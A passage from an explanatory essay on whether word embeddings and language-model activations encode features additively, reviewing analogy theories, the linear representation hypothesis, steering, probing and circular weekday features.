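Royalty makes "throne" 50 times as frequent and gender has no effect on it, so the second difference is zero with or without the logarithm. Being female multiplies the frequency of "gown" by 6 and being royal multiplies it by 4, so the two attributes interact in the ratios but add in the logarithms, like the doubling and tripling factors in the first section.

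"Bee", by contrast, is no more frequent near "woman" or "king" than elsewhere, but it is 20 times as frequent near "queen", because beehives have queens. Separate factors for gender and royalty cannot produce this pattern, and taking logarithms does not remove it. The interaction consists of associations peculiar to any one of the four words. For "queen", these include bees, chess moves and a rock band. "Penguin", which should be more frequent near "king", would contribute with a minus sign.

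For the whole interaction vector to vanish, the second difference must be zero for every context word, which means that

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman) for every c

Pennington, Socher and Manning conjectured in 2014, when they introduced GloVe, that analogies correspond to equal ratios of this kind. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved it for skip-gram in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, assuming that the vectors fit the shifted PMI table exactly and that the context vectors span the whole space. Without the second assumption, an interaction could be orthogonal to every context vector and so have no effect on the table. The proof is a few lines long, much like the argument above. It doesn't explain why the ratios should be equal in real text, or what happens when they are only roughly equal.

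### Random walks and paraphrases

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues made the first rigorous attempt in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016). In their model, a text's topic at each moment is a point that drifts slowly through the space of word vectors. The closer a word's vector is to the direction of the current topic, the more likely the word is to appear next, so words with similar vectors tend to occur together. If the word vectors also spread evenly in all directions, the inner product of two word vectors approximates the PMI of the two words. The model takes the equal ratios as a starting point. According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, it adds a proof that moderate deviations from those ratios do little damage to the vectors.

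The model's weak point is its assumption that word vectors are spread evenly. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite Mimno and Thompson's 2017 finding that skip-gram vectors are not. Allen adds that the model predicts a straight-line relation between the squared length of a vector and the logarithm of its word's frequency, which skip-gram and GloVe vectors do not show. The model also gives each word one vector instead of two, so its table of inner products can't have the negative eigenvalues found in real PMI tables.

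Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney offered a different explanation in 2017, based on paraphrase. They define a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if it has the same distribution of neighbours as the whole set occurring together. Suppose "king" paraphrases {man, royal} and "queen" paraphrases {woman, royal}. The analogy then follows if the vector of a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in the set. To prove that the vectors sum, they had to assume that all words are equally frequent. In real text, a few words are very common and a great many are rare (Zipf's law), and Gittens and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is unrealistic. They also treated skip-gram as if it learned conditional probabilities, but the version with negative sampling does not learn them.

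### Equal sides

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a theorem without such assumptions about the space or the word frequencies. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that, under their conditions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises. Equal csPMI therefore means equal distance. If csPMI(king, queen) equals csPMI(man, woman), and csPMI(king, man) equals csPMI(queen, woman), then the opposite sides of the quadrilateral have equal lengths. On a flat sheet this would be enough for a parallelogram (leaving aside quadrilaterals whose sides cross). In three or more dimensions, one can fold the figure along a diagonal without changing the length of any side. The theorem therefore also requires the four words to lie in one plane.

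Its conditions are still demanding. The fit to the PMI table must be exact, each word's context vector must equal its word vector multiplied by the same constant for every word, and every word must have the same probability of occurring near another copy of itself. In Wikipedia, the correlation between a word's frequency and its frequency of occurring near itself was 0.825, so the last condition is only roughly true. Fournier and Dunbar doubt the coplanarity condition, because the measured offsets are so far from parallel.

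Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the theorem on the 14 categories of the Google analogy set. If csPMI has to be the same for every pair in a relation, then relations in which it varies more should be harder to solve. As predicted, the variance of csPMI correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.70), but part of this correlation comes from currencies, the category with the highest variance and by far the lowest accuracy (9.2%). Without currencies, the correlation in the published table weakens to between −0.5 and −0.6. A country and its currency also occur together a median of just 19 times, compared with 3,436.5 times for well-known countries and their capitals, where accuracy was 95.4%. Word vectors fit the PMI of rare pairs badly, so the low accuracy for currencies may be due to a shortage of data rather than an irregular relation. A direct comparison of csPMI with squared distance for random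 word pairs gave a correlation of 0.50 in the expected direction.

Another finding, reported by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos in 2020, is hard to reconcile with csPMI as the source of the parallelogram. They removed from the training text every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. After the removal, p(king, queen) is zero and csPMI(king, queen) is minus infinity, so by the theorem the two vectors should be infinitely far apart. The trained vectors are not, because they never fit the table exactly. Their positions must depend mainly on the other contexts in which the two words occur.

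### An exact equation with error terms

The most general of these results is that of Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*. They extend paraphrase from single words to sets of words, so that "man is to king as woman is to queen" becomes the claim that {woman, king} and {man, queen} have the same distribution of neighbours. Writing PMI(queen) for the whole row of PMI values that belongs to "queen", they show that

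PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + ρ + (σ − σ\*) − (τ − τ\*)

For each context word c, the terms are:

- ρ = log [p(c | man, queen) / p(c | woman, king)], the paraphrase error. It is zero if c is equally likely near both sets.
- σ = log [p(woman, king | c) / (p(woman | c) p(king | c))]. It measures whether "woman" and "king" occur together near c more often than they would if they were independent there.
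- τ = log [p(woman, king) / (p(woman) p(king))], the same comparison without regard to c.
- σ\* and τ\*, the corresponding quantities for "man" and "queen".

The equation requires only that all the probabilities be above zero. It holds regardless of how the vectors are spread or how frequent the words are. To extend it from PMI rows to word vectors, Allen and Hospedales also assume that compressing the rows to a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves sums. A least-squares fit preserves sums exactly, but they do not prove that word2vec roughly preserves them.

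The equation holds for any four words, whether or not they form an analogy. Its error terms add up to the second difference, so it splits the interaction into parts but doesn't show that the interaction is small. The explanation comes from two further claims, that ρ is small for real analogies and that the σ and τ terms, which come in pairs with opposite signs, largely cancel. Allen and Hospedales illustrate the result with vectors in which the total error is smallest for "queen". This means only that "queen" is the word nearest the predicted point, because the total error is the gap between a word and that point.

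In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar checked the claims about the error terms. They trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and counted co-occurrences in the same text. The step from PMI rows to word vectors was fairly accurate. For the 10,000 most frequent words, the actual vectors had a mean correlation of 0.64 with those predicted by a linear compression, a level they consider possibly good enough.

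The paraphrases did much worse. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs for the BATS analogies, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together within the five-word context window. For the rest, the error terms are undefined. Yet the vectors, made from the same text with the same window, performed as well on BATS as expected.

For pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of frequent words by how closely they paraphrased the given pair. If analogies worked because paraphrase errors were small, the pair from the analogy should rank near the top. Its average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the category. The paraphrase error was smaller than the combined σ and τ terms, but not small compared with the errors of unrelated pairs.

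Allen and Hospedales limited their claims to texts and windows large enough for every relevant combination of words to occur. Counts of three words occurring together are very sparse in a text of this size, so some of the measured error is probably sampling noise, and the paraphrases might hold better in a much larger corpus. But that would not explain the regularities in the vectors that Fournier and Dunbar trained, because those regularities appeared without the data needed to establish the paraphrases.

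### Words as lists of independent attributes

Korchinski, Bahri, Karkada and Wyart proposed a simpler starting point in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Each word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal and noun or adjective, and each attribute has the value +1 or −1. The probability that words i and j occur together is

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × P₁(i, j) × P₂(i, j) × … × P_d(i, j)

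where the factor P₁ depends only on the two words' values for attribute 1, P₂ only on their values for attribute 2, and so on. This is the independence assumption of the "gown" example, now for all words and contexts at once.

Taking logarithms gives PMI(i, j) as a sum with one term per attribute. Each attribute of word i has only two possible values, so for a fixed context word j, the attribute's term can be written as a constant plus a multiple of its value. Every row of the PMI table is therefore the same base row plus, for each attribute, a fixed row multiplied by the word's value for that attribute. This is the additive model, and analogies in it are exact, however strong or weak each attribute's effect is. With d attributes, the table has rank at most d + 1. Eight attributes allow 256 possible words, but nine dimensions are enough to fit their PMI table perfectly. This explains how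 vectors with a few hundred entries could capture most of what matters in a table with 100,000 rows.

In the same model, one can also build word vectors without the logarithm, directly from the table of ratios P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)), by keeping the table's strongest patterns, which are its top eigenvectors. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the table contains one pattern for each attribute k, with a strength s_k between 0 and 1. It also contains one for each pair of attributes, with strength s_k × s_l, one for each triple, and so on. The pattern for a pair is the product of two attributes, so it is an interaction. If all strengths are small and similar, the single-attribute patterns are the strongest, and vectors with few dimensions are nearly additive. But if the strengths vary widely, an interaction can be stronger than a single attribute. For example, two attributes with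 strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a joint pattern of strength 0.72, which would enter the vectors before an attribute of strength 0.1.

For Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google analogy questions, vectors built from logarithms were consistently more accurate than vectors built from raw ratios. Their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added, as the model predicts. Korchinski and colleagues also tried to break the model:

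- They multiplied every co-occurrence probability by random noise. Analogies remained accurate until the vectors had so many dimensions that they began to fit the noise.
- They deleted 85% of the words in a model with 12 attributes, which removes over 97% of the table, and added noise as well. Accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions.
- They set to zero the Wikipedia entries for the word pairs of a relation, in the manner of Chiang and colleagues, and accuracy hardly fell. Male and female words differ in their co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and the deleted entries are a tiny part of that.

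These tests cover random disturbances, which point in no particular direction and so have little effect on the strongest patterns, but the deviations in real language are often systematic. If an attribute affects the contexts of many words in one way and those of many others in another, the difference is itself a strong pattern, and the vectors will include it. Korchinski and colleagues mention two such complications, words with several meanings (such as "bank") and attributes that form hierarchies, but their model covers neither. Also, the good fit to Wikipedia is a fit to accuracy scores on the Google set, which are poor evidence of parallel offsets, as the previous section explained.

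A related paper by Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), derives formulas for how such vectors develop during training. It supplied two of the observations that the attribute model is meant to explain. The first is that the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table already separate aspects of meaning. The second is that analogies at first become more accurate as the vectors include more of these patterns. Both observations count against the 2016 random-walk model. In that model the vectors spread evenly, so all patterns should be equally strong, but in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely.

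### Can the same be expected of hidden layers?

These theories all require that changing one attribute of a word multiply the probability of each context word by a factor that does not depend on the word's other attributes. Arora and colleagues assume this condition, and Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the analogy when the fit is exact. In the attribute model, it follows from independence. In Allen and Hospedales's equation, it is equivalent to the error terms summing to zero.

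The condition is a property of language that word2vec's vectors reflect, and it is more plausible for some attributes than for others. Making a noun plural raises the frequency of "these", "many" and "are" nearby by about the same factor for most nouns, and inflections are the relations with the most consistent offsets. There is less reason to expect a constant factor for relations such as the one between a country and its currency.

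A language model assigns a vector to a whole passage of text, and the "context" is the next word. Here the condition often fails. Suppose "recommend" is twice as likely as usual after a review that calls a film "good" or "not bad", and half as likely after "bad" or "not good". The second difference of the logs is log ½ − log 2 − log 2 + log ½ ≈ −2.8. "Not" reverses the effect of the adjective, so a model that predicts well has to compute an interaction somewhere.

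Even where the condition holds, the hidden layers need not be additive. The derivation works because word2vec compares a word vector directly with a context vector, and training pushes their inner product towards a logarithm of probabilities. In a language model, only the last layer has this form. The activations of earlier layers pass through further nonlinear steps, and training does not directly constrain their inner products. Suppose the final scores for four combinations of two features must be 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are additive. An earlier layer could hold the values 0, 1, 4 and 9, which are not additive because their second difference is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4 rather than 0, and later layers could still produce the same final scores by in effect taking the square root.

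A theory of hidden layers would therefore have to show that training tends to produce additive arrangements rather than the many others that give the same output, which is much harder to prove. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that training generally has no exact mathematical solution, even for two-layer networks. The known exceptions are linear networks under special conditions, such as a squared-error objective and very small starting weights. Korchinski and colleagues take the linear structure that others have found in large language models as a hint that the statistics of language matter there too. If so, hidden layers should be closest to additive for features that affect the text independently of one another, but only measurements on those layers can test this.

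## Do language models still add features the way word vectors do?

The easiest place to look for additive features in a language model is the last layer, because it works much like word2vec. The model has one vector u for the text so far and one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it compares them by inner products. If "queen" and "king" stand for their token vectors, the log odds of one word against the other are

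log [P(queen | u) / P(king | u)] = ⟨u, queen⟩ − ⟨u, king⟩ = ⟨u, queen − king⟩

For a given text, the model's choice between the two words therefore depends only on the difference between their vectors.

### Word pairs at the last layer

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) builds a theory on this equation. It defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include (man, woman) and (king, queen). The concept has a linear representation if the difference vectors of all its pairs are positive multiples of a single vector g.

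It follows that the log odds of "queen" against "king" equal α⟨u, g⟩, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair, so g works as a linear probe for every pair. One can also steer the model by adding to u a vector that has a positive inner product with g and a zero inner product with the directions of unrelated concepts. This raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

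This condition is weaker than additivity because the differences must be parallel but can differ in length. If queen − king is exactly twice woman − man, the concept meets the condition, but the interaction, (queen − king) − (woman − man), equals the gender offset woman − man rather than zero.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, whose token vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Most of the concepts came from BATS, and the others included translations, such as English⇒French, and pairs of a common word and a rarer synonym. Only single-token words have a token vector, which rules out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". This left 11 pairs for male⇒female and between 4 and 63 for the other concepts. For each pair, Park and colleagues measured how far its difference vector extends along the average of the other pairs' differences. In 26 of the 27 concepts,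 the pairs were clearly more aligned with that average than 100,000 random word pairs were. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

Random word pairs are an easier baseline to beat than the shuffled offsets that Fournier and colleagues used, such as France to Beijing, because a random pair usually doesn't link a country to a capital. The result for the 15 country–capital pairs may therefore show only that countries and capitals lie in different regions of the representation space.

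Park and colleagues tested steering on 15 prompts after which the model predicted "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", adding the vector at moderate strength made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" was no longer among the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word at the highest strength was "woman".

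Part of this outcome is guaranteed because log odds at the last layer are a linear function of u. Scaling an added vector scales the shift it causes, and adding two vectors shifts the log odds by the sum of their separate shifts. The experiment does show that a vector averaged over a few word pairs raises the log odds of the right words and leaves those of other words unchanged.

### The causal inner product and its critics

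The theory so far does not fix the angle between two concepts. Multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix and all text vectors by the transpose of its inverse leaves every inner product between a text and a token unchanged, and therefore every prediction too. Such a matrix can turn the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Training depends only on the predictions, so it can't determine which angle is right. Yao and colleagues distinguish the linear hypotheses in their family by which representations count as the same under each one.

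Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, since one word cannot be in both target languages. To find such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept gives no information about its value for a separable one. They arrive at

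⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀ Cov⁻¹ b

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Using this causal inner product amounts to "whitening" the space, which means rescaling it until the token vectors vary equally in all directions. The derivation leaves one free parameter per dimension, and Park and colleagues have no principle for setting them, so they use the simplest values.

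Under this inner product, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. The exceptions mostly made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with translations between languages that have different rules for capital letters. The ordinary inner product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, but not in Google's Gemma-2B.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that near-perpendicular vectors should be expected anyway. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022, or just over one degree from a right angle. Whitening also pushes vectors toward being perpendicular. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all token vectors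 exactly perpendicular, and any invented categories would show the predicted geometry. Golechha and colleagues found much the same in practice with nonsense categories (one includes "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and with random token vectors from an untrained model. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

These experiments address a follow-up paper by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which covers nested categories, such as mammals among animals. It predicts that mammal − animal is perpendicular to animal. In comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines. In the new experiments, shuffling the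 token vectors among the words preserved the right angle when the words for "mammal" were also among those for "animal". When the researchers estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, only the unshuffled vectors kept the right angle.

Another new baseline replaces "animal" with a random category r, and the right angle disappears. Lee and colleagues consider this result trivial. Since mammal and r are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of mammal − r with r is roughly −‖r‖², which is never zero.

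The dispute matters less for additivity than for the rest of the theory. Features can add along directions at any angle, and an invertible matrix turns parallelograms into parallelograms. The argument from high dimensions even makes the alignment of word pairs more impressive, because random difference vectors would be almost perpendicular to their average. A separate objection is that one word pair can stand for several concepts. Golechha and colleagues point out that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring cards in a deck. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that a concept such as truthfulness has no matching pair of tokens.

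The theory also covers only the last layer, because the log-odds equation it starts from does not hold for earlier activations. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together promote linear representations. According to Lee and colleagues, this work also covers only the last layer.

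### Updates that work for more than one word

Inside a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Each part computes a vector and adds it to the activation:

x_new = x + o(x)

This makes every activation a sum by design, but being a sum is not evidence of additive features, because o(x) can depend on x in any way. If the model adds features the way word vectors do, the same update should work for different words.

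Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested this in GPT2-Medium. They asked for the capital of Poland and checked at each layer which word the model would predict if it stopped there. At layer 18 it was "Poland", and after the feedforward update of layer 19 it was "Warsaw". They then ran the model on "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", a repeating pattern that contains nothing about capitals, and replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the layer 19 update from the Poland run. The model predicted "Beijing".

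They ran the same test on all countries in their data, and on two other tasks with an update from one example of each:

| Task | Target became the top word |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% |

The update usually helped even when the target didn't reach first place. For world capitals, the typical rank of the correct city improved from about tenth to third. But the update had no real effect on 37% of the capital questions. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the method worked well on the capital-letter task but less well on the other two.

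These updates work like word2vec offsets and raise some of the same doubts. "Beijing" could rank first because it is close to "China" and the update favours capitals in general, just as "queen" can rank first because it is similar to "king" and "woman". One error, "Vienna" as the capital of Armenia, fits this explanation. The mechanism also appears only in one-to-one relations, and the model does not seem to rely on it when the answer is already in the prompt.

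Activations also contain more than the relation being tested. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", where the same activation may represent that a boat is a vehicle that floats and that the word starts with "b", rhymes with "coat" and is a singular noun. "King", "queen", "man" and "woman" start with four different letters, and there is no reason for the vectors for those letters to form a parallelogram. The second difference of the full activations could therefore be large even if gender and royalty added perfectly.

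The paper does the arithmetic in a subspace, a part of the activation space with fewer dimensions. It finds that arithmetic with meanings works only in a subspace that carries meaning. For surface properties such as a word's first letter, it uses token induction heads, attention components that copy text literally, and gets much higher accuracy than with the full activations. If both findings hold up, additive structure is present in the hidden layers but mixed with other information. The choice of subspace should not depend on whether the analogy comes out right, because in a subspace that leaves out gender altogether, "man" coincides with "woman" and "king" with "queen", which also makes the second difference zero.

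### Relations as linear maps

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues looked for a more flexible kind of linearity. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, describe the method and use it themselves. It starts from s, the activation of a subject such as "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and from o, the final activation from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. The method asks whether one matrix W and one vector b per relation can replace them all:

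o ≈ Ws + b

To find W, one measures how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly, and averages the results over eight examples. This average is too small, so one then multiplies it by a constant.

Hernandez and colleagues evaluated the linear map in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often the map gives the same word as the full model. *Causality* is how often using the map to edit the subject's activation makes the model give a different answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The results varied widely between relations. The map worked for over 80% of the countries in "largest city of a country", but for under 30% of the stars in "constellation of a star".

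A relation can pass this test without having a constant offset. The word2vec offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, so the map only adds b. Suppose two countries have the one-dimensional activations 1 and 3, W is 2, and b is 0. Their capitals are then at 2 and 6. The map is linear, but the step from country to capital is 1 for the first country and 3 for the second. The second difference is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the relation interacts with the country. A linear map does preserve any additivity among the countries themselves.

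### Linear structure and word frequency

Merullo, Smith and colleagues suspected that the training data explains why some relations have such a map and others don't. They studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, at eight points during training. They also studied the finished GPT-J. Their 24 factual relations included capitals, currencies, company headquarters and people's mothers. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object.

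A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59) predicted the score less well. Above a certain average count, causality was consistently over 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues regard as almost perfectly linear. This held no matter when in training a relation reached the threshold, which was about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and some relations became linear below the threshold.

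Lee and colleagues summarise the contrast with country–capital, which is frequent and linear, and company–CEO, which is rare and for which the study found no linear representation. The clearest case is the relation between a star and its constellation, which occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, but causality was only 44%. The model evidently stores these facts in a form that a single linear map doesn't capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave open what that form is. In most other relations, accuracy and causality were close by the end of training.

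Currencies were word2vec's worst category in the study by Ethayarajh and colleagues, and the paired words also rarely appeared together. In language models, currency is the second most linear of the five relations that Merullo and colleagues single out, behind only largest city. The word2vec test requires a constant offset, while the language model test allows any linear map. Still, the result suggests that word2vec failed on currencies because it had too little data rather than because the relation is irregular.

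Noise in the vectors of rare words may also be part of the explanation. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared how different models represent the same English words and found that the models agree more about frequent words. The disagreement shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does. But noise can't fully explain the constellations, because a model with only noisy information about them should not get 84% right.

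The evidence on frequency is correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not add sentences about chief executives to the training text to see whether a linear map would form, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. They also used the linearity scores to estimate how often a word appears in the training text. On relations left out of the fitting, the estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, but some were far off. From the relation between Prince Harry and his mother, they estimated that "Princess Diana" occurs 131 times in GPT-J's training data, when the true number is 27,094.

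### What do probes and steering prove?

Most of the evidence for intermediate layers concerns one feature at a time. Examples in the survey by Lee and colleagues include the sentiment of film reviews in GPT2-small and Pythia, and the latitude and longitude of places in LLaMA-2 and Pythia. For sentiment, both probing and steering work less well towards the end than in the middle layers. They work best in those middle layers, which the theory of Park, Choe and Veitch does not cover.

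*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that a linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt passed two random numbers through 256 fixed cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network, and used linear probes to try to recover the numbers from the network's activations. With about 100 units, probes on an untrained network with random weights were almost as accurate as probes on a trained one. The probes work because, given enough random nonlinear functions of a quantity, some weighted sum of them will come close to that quantity.

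To tell the two networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse. Their "reverse predictivity" is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of the features can predict. With 1,024 units, all the trained networks allowed perfect probes, but the reverse scores differed:

| Network | Variance predicted from the two features |
|---|---|
| Untrained | about 20% |
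| Trained | 78% |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 99% |

The reverse score measures how well the additive model from the first section fits if the features are known. Suppose the activation is (a₁, a₂, 10a₁a₂), where the two features are independent and each is on half the time. Probes can read both features perfectly from the first two entries, but the best additive fit predicts only 68% of the activation's variance. The remaining 32% comes from the interaction between the features.

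Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers, mostly on computer-generated scenes for which they knew all the features. The networks had more linear structure than random ones but were well short of purely linear. The researchers did not test language models, where a low score would be harder to interpret because the unexplained variance would include variance from every feature they had not listed. A feature that lies on a curve also lowers the score.

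Steering, unlike probing, tests whether the rest of the network responds to a direction, but it does not always work even with a single vector. Tan and colleagues studied this unreliability in 2024, and Lee and colleagues list their paper among the critical discussions of the linear representation hypothesis. Changing one feature at a time, as Park and colleagues did, can't show whether two features interact. Testing for an interaction requires running the model on the same text four times, with no added vector, with the first, with the second and with both, and computing the second difference of the outputs. If the vectors are added at the last layer, the second difference in log odds is always zero, so the test is informative only at earlier layers.

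Even there, a nonzero second difference would not show where the interaction arises. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(z), where z starts at −1 and each steering vector raises it by 1. The output is 0 with neither vector, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both. The second difference is 1 because of the ReLU, even though the two vectors added exactly in the activation. To find out whether the model itself represents two features as a sum, one would also have to compare the activation after adding both vectors with the activation the model produces for a text that naturally contains both features.

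## Which structures inside networks are not sums of independent features?

Lee and colleagues list several findings as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, including weekdays on a circle, numbers on a spiral and token positions in concentric layers. These findings conflict with different parts of the hypothesis. A circle conflicts with the claim that each feature has a single direction, but a circular feature can still be added to others. Concentric layers conflict with the claim that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Only interactions between features conflict with the claim that representations are sums of independent features. Possible examples are combinations such as the exclusive or, and relations such as which of two animals is sitting on the other.

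### Weekdays on a circle

Weekdays do not fit well on a line. If Monday is at 1 and Sunday at 7, two neighbouring days are as far apart as possible. A circle avoids this by giving day number d two coordinates:

f(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders that point in similar directions. Then they rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the results. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one contained the weekdays, one the months and one the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle.

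Two coordinates may represent two separate features, such as latitude and longitude, rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The coordinates of points on a unit circle are not independent because their squares always sum to 1, so if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

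To make room for such features, Engels and colleagues replace the single numbers of the additive model with short lists of numbers:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ holds the coordinates of feature i, and the matrix Vᵢ maps them into the activation space. Suppose f₁ encodes the weekday and f₂ encodes the sentence's tense. Changing Monday to Tuesday then adds V₁(f₁(Tuesday) − f₁(Monday)) regardless of the tense, so the second difference is zero. This is true whatever shape the weekdays form.

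That is why Chris Olah's definition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, counts such features as linear, and Engels and colleagues agree that theirs are linear in this sense. Olah's other condition, that intensity corresponds to scaling, does restrict the shape, because the whole circle has to shrink towards a point as the feature weakens. The circles in GPT-2 seem to do this. Their radius grows along a separate "intensity" direction, so Engels and colleagues think the shape is best described as a cone.

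To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation of the stated day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, where no weekday lies, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

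A circle does not always have this role. GPT-2 has circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right. Engels and colleagues also found few curved features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether others are rare, have more than two dimensions or were missed by their search.

### A ring or seven spokes?

According to Olah, finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a real multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues saw something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does.

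*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined this shift in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that it means little. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The model represents the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the circle. When the model was asked to predict the hour at which a train leaves, steering the weekday halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while steering equally far along the time-of-day direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

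Prompts that are uncertain about the day don't fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle either. When a prompt said that a flight leaves "sometimes" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. When Gupta and colleagues steered the activation around the circle at constant speed in layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between.

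On this evidence, the weekday circle consists of seven directions that share a plane, like the five directions in the first section's example of superposition. Each day could then be an ordinary one-dimensional feature whose length reflects how certain the day is. Seven such directions would also be reducible under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, because one can rotate the axes so that the second coordinate is zero only on Mondays, which separates Monday from the other days.

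Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the steps because a substantial part of them comes from the scores for the weekday names themselves. They also point out that weekdays are already discrete, so continuous quantities such as colour might behave differently.

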